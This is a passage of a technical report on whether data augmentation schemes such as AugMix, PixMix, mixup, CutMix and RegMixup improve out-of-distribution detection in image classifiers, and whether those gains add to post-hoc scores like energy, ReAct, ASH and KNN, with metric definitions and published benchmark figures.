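# Data augmentation and out-of-distribution detection: which schemes help, and whether the gains add to post-hoc scoring

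## What out-of-distribution detection is and how post-hoc scores work

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that fall outside the categories a machine learning model can handle. Most research on it concerns image classifiers. A neural network trained to sort photographs into cats, dogs and horses has no output for "something else", so if it is shown a car, it returns an animal, sometimes with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%.

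The cats, dogs and horses are in-distribution (ID) images and the car is an out-of-distribution (OOD) image. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that appears often in this literature, uses the same example. It classifies images as ID or OOD by their label, so a blurred dog is still ID because "dog" is one of the training classes.

Researchers have two broad ways to make a classifier better at out-of-distribution detection. They can change its training, for instance by data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images (distorted, recoloured, or blended with other pictures). Or they can leave the trained network unchanged and compute a more informative number, called a post-hoc score, from its internal values. The two can be combined, since augmentation acts during training and a post-hoc score acts afterwards. Whether their improvements add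 up has to be tested, and that requires exact definitions.

### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

A detector consists of a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$. The score is a single number for image $x$, and in this report a higher score means the image is more likely to be in-distribution. The detector accepts the image if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and rejects it otherwise. Practitioners usually choose $\lambda$ so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images, which requires no out-of-distribution examples.

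To compare scores without committing to one threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves. As Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, the area under it has a plain meaning:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{\text{ID}}) > S(x_{\text{OOD}})\big)$$

It is the probability that a random ID image outscores a random OOD image. A coin flip gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

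Suppose four animal photographs receive scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and three pictures of cars receive 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing every animal with every car makes twelve pairs. The animals at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all three cars, giving six correctly ordered pairs. The animals at 0.6 and 0.4 each outscore two cars, giving four more. Ten of the twelve pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 83.3%.

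The other common metric, FPR95, is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when the threshold lets through 95% of ID images, so lower is better. With only four animals, the threshold has to let all of them through, which puts it at 0.4. One of the three cars, with a score of 0.7, also gets through, so FPR95 is 33%.

Papers differ on which group they call "positive", and the choice changes only one metric, the false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positive class, so the detector must catch 95% of the cars, and the false positives are animals that it wrongly rejects. In the toy example, this requires a threshold just above 0.7, which rejects two of the four animals, so the false positive rate is 50% instead of 33%. The AUROC is 83.3% under either convention, because swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the score leaves every pair in the same order.

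AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all seven scores, or adding ten to each, leaves the same ten pairs correctly ordered. A training method that shrinks every image's score by the same factor therefore leaves AUROC unchanged, even if the shrinkage looks large in a plot.

### From image to softmax

A classifier turns an image into probabilities in stages. Many layers of computation first reduce the pixels to a list of numbers $h(x)$, the features, which are the activations of the layer before the last. A ResNet-50, a standard network for this kind of work, has 2,048 of them. The last layer then multiplies the features by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant for each class:

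$$z = W^\top h(x) + b$$

This yields one raw number per class, the logit $z_k$. Finally the softmax function turns the $K$ logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Post-hoc scores differ mainly in which stage of the classifier they take information from, and each stage discards some of what it receives. The last layer discards any part of the feature vector that its weights map to zero. The softmax then discards the overall level of the logits, because adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change its output.

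### Scores from the outputs: MSP, MLS and energy

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) measures a network's output confidence. "A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" showed that this probability is a poor guide to how often the network is right, but that it tends to be lower on unfamiliar images than on correctly classified ones, which is the only difference a detector needs.

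MSP runs into trouble when many classes resemble each other. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, noted that a network with a thousand classes may split its probability among several similar breeds of dog. MSP is then low for a perfectly familiar image. They proposed the maximum logit score instead:

$$S_{\text{MLS}}(x) = \max_k z_k$$

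MLS measures logit size. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten fairly distinct classes, switching from MSP to MLS raised AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22%. With the 365 scene classes of Places365 as the known classes, it raised average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%.

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, takes in all the logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

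Physics-inspired models define energy with a minus sign, so that familiar inputs have low energy. The formula above is the negative of that quantity, which keeps "higher means known". The largest logit dominates the sum, so energy also measures logit size, and it behaves like a smooth version of MLS. The three scores obey an exact relation:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}} = S_{\text{MLS}} - S_{\text{energy}}$$

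The log of MSP is thus the maximum logit minus the energy score. Two images with logits (10, 4, 2) and (6, 0, −2) have identical softmax outputs, with an MSP of 0.997, but differ by 4 in both maximum logit and energy score. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave an ID image and a picture of a house number softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. An image with logits (10, 10, 2), perhaps an animal halfway between cat and dog, has an MSP of 0.5, although its maximum logit is 10 and its energy score is 10.7.

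The gain from switching to the energy score depends on the metric. On a CIFAR-10 network, averaged over six OOD sets, Liu and colleagues cut FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% but raised AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%. With house numbers as the OOD set, FPR95 improved and AUROC fell. FPR95 is measured at one point on the ROC curve, while AUROC summarizes the whole curve, so figures in one metric can't be converted into the other.

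Energy remains the default logit score in recent work, with refinements. *TriScore* (2026) keeps the formula but first subtracts from each logit its average over known images, on the grounds that some classes get large logits whatever the image. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that the average logit is often similar for known and unknown images, but that the logits peak higher for known images and are flatter for unknown ones. Its score is the average gap between the largest logit and the rest.

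Rescaling all scores by the same positive factor never changes AUROC, but rescaling all logits this way can reorder the MSP scores. If training halves every logit of every image, every maximum logit also halves, so the images keep their order and the AUROC of MLS is unchanged. The order can change under MSP because softmax is not linear. For example, images with logits (10, 9, 0) and (10, 8, 8) have MSPs of 0.73 and 0.79, so the second ranks higher. Halving all six logits changes the MSPs to 0.62 and 0.58, so the first ranks higher.

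### Scores that alter the activation pattern: ReAct and ASH

ReAct and ASH modify the features before the last layer computes the logits, then apply the energy score. Both rely on the activation pattern, which is how an image's total activation is spread across the features.

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, compared the features of a ResNet-50 on known and unknown images. On known images the average activation was nearly constant from one feature to the next. On unknown images it varied much more, with sharp positive spikes in a few features, and a spike can push up a logit and with it the confidence. Their remedy is to clip every feature at a ceiling $c$:

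$$\bar{h}_i = \min(h_i, c)$$

They set $c$ to the 90th percentile of activations on known images, which was 1.00 for their ImageNet network. On four OOD sets, clipping at the 90th percentile raised AUROC from 86.17% to 92.95%, but clipping at the 65th lowered it to 74.14% because it cut into the ordinary activations of known images. Clipping also lowered classification accuracy slightly, from 75.08% to 73.75%. A user can avoid this by classifying accepted images with the original features.

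ASH, short for activation shaping, comes from Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It takes its cutoff from the image itself and needs no training statistics. The steps are:

1. Find the $p$-th percentile of this image's features and set everything below it to zero. The pruning share $p$ is usually between 60 and 95%.
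2. Treat the survivors in one of three ways. ASH-P leaves them as they are. ASH-B sets each of them to $s_1/n$, where $s_1$ is the sum of all features before pruning and $n$ is the number of survivors. ASH-S multiplies each of them by $e^{s_1/s_2}$, where $s_2$ is the sum after pruning.
3. Pass the result through the last layer and compute the energy score.

A small network with five features and two classes shows how the two methods differ. The cat logit is the sum of the first three features, and the dog logit is the sum of the last two. A car produces the features (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 3.0), with a spike in the fifth. A real dog produces (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.9, 1.2). ReAct caps each feature at $c = 1$, and ASH prunes 60% of the features, which leaves two.

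| Treatment | Car's features afterwards | Energy, car | Energy, dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 3.0) | 3.46 | 2.24 |
| ReAct | (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 1.0) | 1.77 | 2.07 |
| ASH-P | (0, 0, 0, 0.4, 3.0) | 3.43 | 2.22 |
| ASH-B | (0, 0, 0, 2.0, 2.0) | 4.02 | 2.40 |
| ASH-S | (0, 0, 0, 1.30, 9.73) | 11.03 | 6.28 |

In the ASH-S row, the car's features sum to 4.0 before pruning and 3.4 after it, so the multiplier is $e^{4.0/3.4} \approx 3.24$. Without treatment, the car wrongly scores higher than the dog. ReAct corrects the order by clipping the spike. No version of ASH corrects it, because a spike is by definition among the strongest features and survives the pruning, and ASH-S then amplifies it.

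The example pair was chosen to favour clipping, but ASH does well on real networks. On the same ResNet-50 benchmark, Djurisic and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 95.12% for ASH-S, 92.95% for ReAct and 89.04% for ASH-P. Most of the benefit thus came from the rescaling. Rescaling helps when the surviving activations are larger for known images than for unknown ones, and hurts when they are smaller. This depends on the trained network, so a change in training can make ASH better or worse.

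### Scores from distance: Mahalanobis and KNN

Distance scores ignore the last layer. They compare the features of the new image with stored features of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, modelled each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points in feature space, with its own centre $\hat\mu_c$ and a spread $\hat\Sigma$ common to all classes. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest centre:

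$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -\big(h(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} \big(h(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$

The matrix $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ scales distance by direction, so a deviation counts for little where the training features vary widely and for a lot where they hardly vary. The full method also perturbs the input slightly and combines several layers.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the assumption of bell-shaped clouds on real features, and it failed. Their KNN score (for $k$ nearest neighbours) does without it. It scales every feature vector to length one, $\hat h = h/\lVert h\rVert$, finds the $k$-th closest training image, and takes minus the distance:

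$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert \hat h(x) - \hat h_{(k)} \rVert$$

They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. On a network with ordinary training the average FPR95 was 29.15%, against 37.94% for the Mahalanobis score.

Scaling the feature vector to length one removes its magnitude, which some other scores rely on. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, call MLS and energy "magnitude aware" and find that known images tend to have longer feature vectors than unknown ones. A training method that evened out those lengths would therefore remove information that MLS and energy use, without affecting KNN.

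*Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and Teoh, 2023) describes a trade-off between classifier-based and distance-based scores. Classifier scores are low near the boundary between two classes, where a fox might fall between cat and dog, but they can be far too high for images far from all the training data. Distance scores are reliably low for those distant images but tend to miss cases like the fox.

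How well distance scores work also depends on the network. In the ReAct experiments, the Mahalanobis score reached an average AUROC of 55.47% on a ResNet-50, barely above chance. Park and colleagues report 90.93% for the same score on another ResNet-50 with higher accuracy. The test sets and implementations also differ, so training may explain only part of the gap.

Four more scores appear in the comparisons:

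- GradNorm, from Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, is the size of the last-layer gradient of the divergence between the softmax output and a uniform distribution.
- SHE stores one typical feature vector per class and measures how far the new image's features lie from it.
- NNGuide, the method of Park and colleagues, multiplies the energy score by the image's similarity to its nearest high-energy-score training images.
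- GRAM, from Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, checks whether products between pairs of feature channels stay within the ranges observed in training.

### The OpenOOD test sets

An AUROC means little unless the reader knows which OOD images it was measured on. Zhang and colleagues defined four benchmarks, each with a hard group of OOD datasets (near-OOD) and an easy one (far-OOD).

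| Known classes | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of objects in 10 and 100 classes. Their out-of-distribution test sets are grouped as near or far by meaning. The near sets also show specific objects, such as bottles and apples, while the far sets contain handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), surface patterns and scenes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection, so a detector cannot separate them by image quality or style. Zhang and colleagues removed images whose content overlapped with the known classes, 1,203 from Tiny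 ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365.

ImageNet-1K has a thousand classes of larger photographs, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset that takes less compute to train on. SSB-hard contributes 49,000 images from 980 other categories of the parent ImageNet collection, and NINCO contributes 5,879 hand-picked images. Zhang and colleagues judged that, with a thousand diverse known classes, meaning no longer clearly separates near from far, so they ran the detectors and grouped the sets by how hard they were to detect. "Near-OOD" on ImageNet therefore means "difficult for existing detectors", and low scores on that group are partly a result of how it was chosen. Park and colleagues note that no strict criterion exists and cite an earlier grouping that counted iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near, though both are in the far group here.

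Small differences between methods are also harder to judge on ImageNet-1K than on the smaller benchmarks. For the CIFAR sets and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times per method and reported the spread. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, the energy score had a standard deviation of 0.46 points, so a gain of a few tenths of a point could be chance. Their ImageNet-1K figures for post-hoc scores come from a single downloaded network and have no reported spread.

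### Gain and stacking

Let $\text{AUROC}(A, S)$ be the result of a network trained with augmentation $A$ under score $S$. The gain of the augmentation under that score is

$$G(A, S) = \text{AUROC}(A, S) - \text{AUROC}(\text{plain}, S)$$

where "plain" is the same network trained without $A$. Both terms use the same score, so the gain isolates the effect of the training. An augmentation *stacks* with a stronger post-hoc score $S$ if

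$$G(A, S) \ge G(A, \text{MSP})$$

Stacking is partial if $G(A, S)$ is positive but smaller than the gain under MSP. It fails if $G(A, S)$ is negative, whatever the gain under MSP. Testing for stacking therefore takes four measurements, from two networks under two scores. For example, Zhang and colleagues report that the augmentation AugMix raised near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 76.02% to 77.49% under MSP and from 78.17% to 82.16% under ASH. The gain is 1.47 points under MSP and 3.99 under ASH, so AugMix stacks with ASH in this case.

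The definition of stacking uses AUROC points, but a one-point gain removes a larger share of the errors when AUROC is already high. AUROC is the share of ID–OOD pairs in the right order, so the distance to 100% is the share in the wrong order. Going from 75% to 76% corrects one wrong pair in 25, while going from 96% to 97% corrects one in four. Strong scores on easy test sets also leave little room for gains in points. Plain training with ASH already reaches 95.74% on ImageNet-1K far-OOD, so no augmentation can add more than 4.26 points there. Suppose an augmentation lifts MSP from 85% to 87% and ASH from 95% to 96%. That is only partial stacking by the definition, yet it removes 13% of the remaining errors under MSP and 20% under ASH. Similarly, a drop from 95% to 94% increases the errors by a fifth.

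## The augmentation schemes and what their inventors measured

Most of the augmentations in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tables were developed for other problems. Their inventors wanted higher accuracy, or accuracy that holds up under blur, noise and bad weather, and only some of them also tested OOD detection. *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions* (Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues, 2022) classes AugMix, RandAugment and Cutout (which blanks out a square patch of each training image) as methods for domain generalisation, meaning accuracy on known classes under new conditions. When the inventors did test detection, they mostly compared several networks under one score. Testing whether the gains from augmentation add to those from post-hoc scoring also requires comparing several scores.

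All the schemes below start from an image that has already been randomly cropped and sometimes flipped left to right. The plain network is trained with this augmentation too.

### Schemes that alter the image and keep the label

In 2018 Ekin Cubuk and colleagues at Google published AutoAugment, which searches for the combination of simple operations (rotating, shearing, shifting, reducing the number of colours and so on) that gives the best accuracy on held-out images. The search takes a lot of computation. RandAugment, from the same group a year later, replaces it with chance:

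1. Fix a list of 14 operations.
2. For each training image, draw $N$ of them at random, each equally likely.
3. Apply them one after another, all at the same strength $M$.

The user tunes only $N$ and $M$. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Cubuk's group chose two operations at strength 9. TrivialAugment, by Samuel Müller and Frank Hutter (2021), leaves nothing to tune. It applies one random operation per image at a random strength.

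Chaining operations has a cost. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, pointed out that a long chain can quickly degrade an image until it no longer resembles a real photograph. Their scheme runs several short chains side by side and averages the results:

1. Make three copies of the image and send each through its own chain of one to three random operations.
2. Draw three random weights that sum to one, and use them to average the copies into $x_{\text{aug}}$.
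3. Draw a random share $m$ between 0 and 1 and blend the average with the clean image: $x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}$.

For example, a pixel might have brightness 80 in the clean image and 100, 200 and 50 in the three copies. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the copies an average of 120, and with a weight of $m = 0.6$ on the clean image, the final value is 96. The clean image still contributes to the result, however strongly the chains distort the copies.

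AugMix also has a second part, a consistency loss. The training program makes two augmented versions of each image and runs them through the network together with the clean one, which gives three sets of class probabilities, $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. Let $\bar p$ be their average. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(p_0, y) + \gamma \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}\Big(\text{KL}[p_0\|\bar p] + \text{KL}[p_1\|\bar p] + \text{KL}[p_2\|\bar p]\Big)$$

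CE is the ordinary classification loss, $\gamma$ is a weight, and KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The second term (the Jensen-Shannon divergence) is zero if the network gives the same probabilities for the clean image and both augmented versions. If a two-class network gives (0.9, 0.1) for the clean image and the first augmented version but (0.3, 0.7) for the second, the divergence is 0.19.

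Most of AugMix's improvement on corrupted images comes from the mixing chains rather than the consistency loss. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, a plain WideResNet had an error rate of 26.9%. Mixing chains alone reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the loss reduced it to 11.2%. The loss requires three images in memory for every one in plain training, so some later users leave it out. "AugMix" in a results table can therefore mean training with or without the loss.

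Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PIXMIX*, argued that earlier schemes add variety or randomness but little structure. They collected 14,230 fractals (patterns that repeat at many scales) from the art site DeviantArt and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are synthetic pictures that strongly activate particular neurons in a network. PixMix blends these pictures into the training images:

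1. With probability one half, apply a random operation to the clean image.
2. Draw a number of rounds between zero and four.
3. In each round, pick either one of the collected pictures or a freshly altered copy of the clean image, and blend it in by adding or by multiplying pixel values, with random weights.

Images go through two rounds on average, and roughly one in ten comes out unaltered. The label never changes, so a dog image combined with a fractal is still labeled "dog".

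StyleAugment trains on photographs that a style-transfer program has repainted with the colours and textures of other pictures, typically paintings. The repainting preserves shapes. The best-known set of such images is Stylized ImageNet (SIN in the tables below), which Robert Geirhos and colleagues built after finding that ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al.) introduced DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through a damaged neural network. The method takes an image-to-image network, such as one for compression or sharpening, and randomly alters its internals, for instance by zeroing some weights or flipping their signs. The resulting images are still recognisable, but they are distorted in ways that hand-written operations don't cover.

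### Label smoothing, mixup, CutMix and RegMixup

The usual label for a dog photograph puts 1 on "dog" and 0 on every other class. Label smoothing moves a small share $\varepsilon$ of that weight from the true class to all $K$ classes:

$$y'_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, "dog" gets 0.91 and each other class gets 0.01. Label smoothing leaves the image alone, so it isn't an augmentation, but many training recipes include both. It matters for detection because of how the classification loss works. That loss, the cross-entropy, is

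$$\text{CE}(p, y) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log p_k$$

With the usual label, the loss keeps falling as the predicted probability of "dog" approaches 1, but with the smoothed label it is lowest at 0.91 and rises if the network becomes more confident than that.

Mixup, which Hongyi Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2018, softens labels as a by-product of blending images. It takes two random training images and averages both the pixels and the labels:

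$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

A blend of 70% dog and 30% cat gets the label 0.7 dog, 0.3 cat. The blending share $\lambda$ (here not the detector's threshold) comes from a Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution. A small $\alpha$ such as 0.2 puts most draws near 0 or 1, so one image usually dominates. At $\alpha = 1$ all shares are equally likely, and a large $\alpha$ produces blends close to half and half.

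Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, separated the effect of the images from the effect of the labels. They blended images as mixup does but gave each blend the full label of the image with the larger share. The resulting network was no better calibrated than one trained without mixup. (A calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%.) Mixup's softened labels therefore seem to be what moderates the network's confidence.

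CutMix, from Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, pastes a rectangle of one image into another:

$$\tilde x = \mathbf{M} \odot x_A + (\mathbf{1}-\mathbf{M}) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda) y_B$$

The mask $\mathbf{M}$ is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 outside it, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For an image of width $W$ and height $H$, the rectangle measures $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ by $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, so it covers a share $1-\lambda$ of the image. With $\lambda = 0.75$ and a 224 by 224 pixel image, the program pastes a 112 by 112 pixel cat patch into the dog picture and labels the result 0.75 dog, 0.25 cat. If the rectangle runs over the edge, the program recomputes $\lambda$ from the part inside the image. Yun and colleagues drew $\lambda$ uniformly. They argue that pasting is better than blending because a pasted image looks natural except at the seam,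 while a mixup image is ambiguous everywhere.

Hebbalaguppe and colleagues use the same kind of cut-and-paste picture, but they add noise, fog or blur to it and label it as an extra class, "none of the known ones". A half-dog, half-cat picture, which CutMix labels as partly dog and partly cat, becomes an example of an unknown input. This method trains a detector directly and belongs to a different family from the augmentations here.

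Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, started from a weakness in how people run mixup. Since $\lambda$ is almost never exactly 0 or 1, a mixup network hardly ever sees a clean image with a clean label. It learns to hedge on everything. RegMixup restores the clean images by adding the mixup loss to the ordinary one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}\big(p(x_i), y_i\big) + \eta\,\text{CE}\big(p(\tilde x_i), \tilde y_i\big)$$

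RegMixup sets $\eta = 1$. Because every batch also contains clean images, it can use much stronger blending than mixup. The $\alpha$ tuned for accuracy was 0.3 for mixup on both CIFAR sets, while for RegMixup it was 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100. At $\alpha = 20$, about two thirds of the blends give each image a share between 0.42 and 0.58. RegMixup takes about 1.5 times as long to train as plain training, and mixup about 1.2 times as long.

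Pinto and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes, blended each pair at 20 evenly spaced shares, and measured the entropy of the network's output, which is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes. A plain network had low entropy at nearly every share, while a mixup network had raised entropy at nearly every share, including those close to the clean images. A RegMixup network had low entropy at both ends and high entropy in between, which is the pattern that suits out-of-distribution detection.

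### The inventors' own detection tests

AugMix measured calibration but not out-of-distribution detection, although its subtitle mentions uncertainty. Averaged over four networks, calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 23.0% to 8.5%. Calibration is a poor guide to detection. For example, a network trained to classify animals could give every picture 80% confidence, including pictures of cars. If it classified 80% of the animals correctly, it would be perfectly calibrated on animals, but its confidence could not be used to tell them from cars.

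Yun and colleagues did test OOD detection. They trained a PyramidNet-200, a large network, on CIFAR-100 and scored images with MSP. Five of their seven OOD sets contained photographs, some of them the same photographs prepared in two ways, and the other two were different kinds of random noise.

| Training | Average AUROC, all seven sets | Five photograph sets | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
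| Plain | 87.3 | 86.2 | 89.2 | 90.7 |
| Mixup | 49.3 | 64.1 | 0.8 | 23.4 |
| Cutout | 68.7 | 84.2 | 35.6 | 24.3 |
| CutMix | 94.4 | 92.3 | 99.8 | 99.7 |

The mixup network's AUROC of 0.8% on uniform noise means it was more confident about almost every noise image than about almost any real one. Cutout lost 18.6 points on the seven-set average but only two on photographs, so almost all of its loss came from the noise sets. CutMix gained about six points on photographs as well, so its advantage in this test doesn't depend on the noise sets.

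The same six authors then surveyed a wider range of training methods. *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods* (Chun, Oh and colleagues, 2020) concluded that certain simple regularisers are strong baselines for robustness and uncertainty. The PixMix paper, however, cites the study as evidence that augmentations can make classifiers more accurate on corrupted images but worse at OOD detection. PixMix was an attempt to avoid that trade-off.

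The PixMix comparison is the widest of the inventors' tests. It averages AUROC over seven OOD sets: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (every value is −1 or 1), computer-generated blobs, Textures, SVHN, and the scene datasets LSUN and Places69 (69 categories). PixMix doesn't name the score it uses but refers to the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, so the score is presumably MSP.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
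|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.9 | 77.7 | 79.7 |
| Cutout | 91.4 | 74.3 | 81.7 |
| Mixup | 88.2 | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| CutMix | 92.0 | 74.4 | 78.4 |
| AutoAugment | 93.2 | 80.4 | 84.4 |
| AugMix (no consistency loss) | 89.2 | 84.9 | 84.2 |
| SIN | – | – | 84.8 |
| PixMix | 97.0 | 89.3 | 85.7 |

On ImageNet, every scheme in the table that keeps the label gained and both schemes that mix labels lost, but other results don't fit this pattern as neatly. In a separate table, the same authors tested two ways of distorting images with a randomly altered neural network. One of them, Noise2Net, reached 84.8%. The other uses EDSR, a sharpening network that is also one of DeepAugment's two generators, and it fell to 71.7%, below even mixup. Yet the EDSR variant did better than Noise2Net on corrupted images and slightly better than PixMix, with a corruption error of 65.4 against PixMix's 65.8 and 78.2 for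 plain training. Keeping the label therefore doesn't guarantee a gain, and robustness to corruption doesn't predict detection. Results can also vary with the data set and the metric. AugMix lost 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 but gained 7.2 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, mixup lowered AUROC by 7.5 points but raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 48.6% to 51.3%.

On ImageNet, PixMix leads SIN by 0.9 points and AutoAugment by 1.3, with no reported spread between runs. Its lead is much larger on the CIFAR sets, a result that surprised Hendrycks and colleagues. One might expect PixMix to make unknown pictures harder to reject, because it trains a network to treat strange-looking pictures as ordinary members of known classes.

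In their ablations on CIFAR-100, blending in only altered copies of the clean image, without fractals or feature visualisations, raised AUROC from 77.7% to 86.5%, so about three quarters of the improvement came from the mixing procedure. Blending in real photographs from the web gave 86.2%, compared with 88.9% for fractals alone.

The choice of test sets explains more. Hendrycks and colleagues give results for each OOD set in one experiment, where they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on the scene classes of Places365 with PixMix for ten epochs. In that experiment, ImageNet photographs replaced LSUN as an OOD set.

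| OOD set | Plain | PixMix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2 | 100.0 | +27.8 |
| Rademacher noise | 47.7 | 100.0 | +52.3 |
| Blobs | 41.9 | 100.0 | +58.1 |
| Textures | 66.6 | 80.3 | +13.7 |
| SVHN | 96.6 | 99.5 | +2.9 |
| ImageNet | 63.0 | 71.5 | +8.5 |
| Places69 | 61.5 | 62.3 | +0.8 |

PixMix raised the average by 23.4 points, but 84% of that gain came from the three computer-generated sets. The mean improvement on the other four was 6.5 points. On Places69, which contains unfamiliar kinds of scenes and is the closest of these sets to a near-OOD test, the improvement was less than one point. PixMix would therefore help far less with unfamiliar photographs than the average suggests.

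### RegMixup and the choice of score

Pinto and colleagues ran their detection tests on the CIFAR sets with a WideResNet and a ResNet-50, and on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, averaging over five training runs. For ImageNet they used one OOD set, ImageNet-O, whose makers selected photographs that a ResNet-50 confidently mistakes for known classes. These are the AUROC figures for the WideResNet and for ImageNet:

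| Known classes | OOD set | Plain | Mixup | AugMix | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.61 | 83.17 | 89.78 | 89.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.00 | 87.53 | 91.3 | 96.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.44 | 84.02 | 88.99 | 90.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.06 | 78.37 | 81.10 | 81.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.68 | 78.68 | 76.64 | 89.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 80.99 | 80.61 | 80.56 | 83.13 |
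| ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-O | 55.97 | 55.54 | 56.91 | 57.05 |

RegMixup beat plain training in every row. The improvement ranges from 0.21 points, with one CIFAR set as the known classes and the other as the unknown, to 9.64 points on SVHN with CIFAR-100 as the known classes. On ImageNet-O all four networks are only a little better than chance.

The columns of this table use different scores, which matters for whether the gains from augmentation add to those from post-hoc scoring. Pinto and colleagues considered entropy, MSP, energy, a Mahalanobis-type distance, and the Dempster-Shafer uncertainty $K / (K + \sum_k e^{z_k})$. The Dempster-Shafer uncertainty falls whenever the energy score rises, so the two rank images identically and have the same AUROC. Pinto and colleagues used Dempster-Shafer for most networks because it did slightly better in most cases, but they switched to entropy for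 mixup because Dempster-Shafer made its results worse.

They did this to be fair to mixup, and it does give mixup its best result. But the difference between two columns then no longer compares two networks under the same score. Mixup's deficit under the energy score must also be larger than the table shows, though they give no figures for it. This remark, in an appendix, is an early sign that a label-mixing scheme can get worse when the score changes from softmax-based to logit-based. MSP was slightly worse than the other scores in many situations, and the distance score did well on CIFAR-10 and very poorly on CIFAR-100.

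Pinto and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the other settings by classification accuracy. They argued that nobody should tune on OOD results, since real OOD inputs aren't known in advance. But they also chose the OOD score separately for each method, which fits poorly with that principle because it presumably required looking at the detection results.

### The same scheme in different hands

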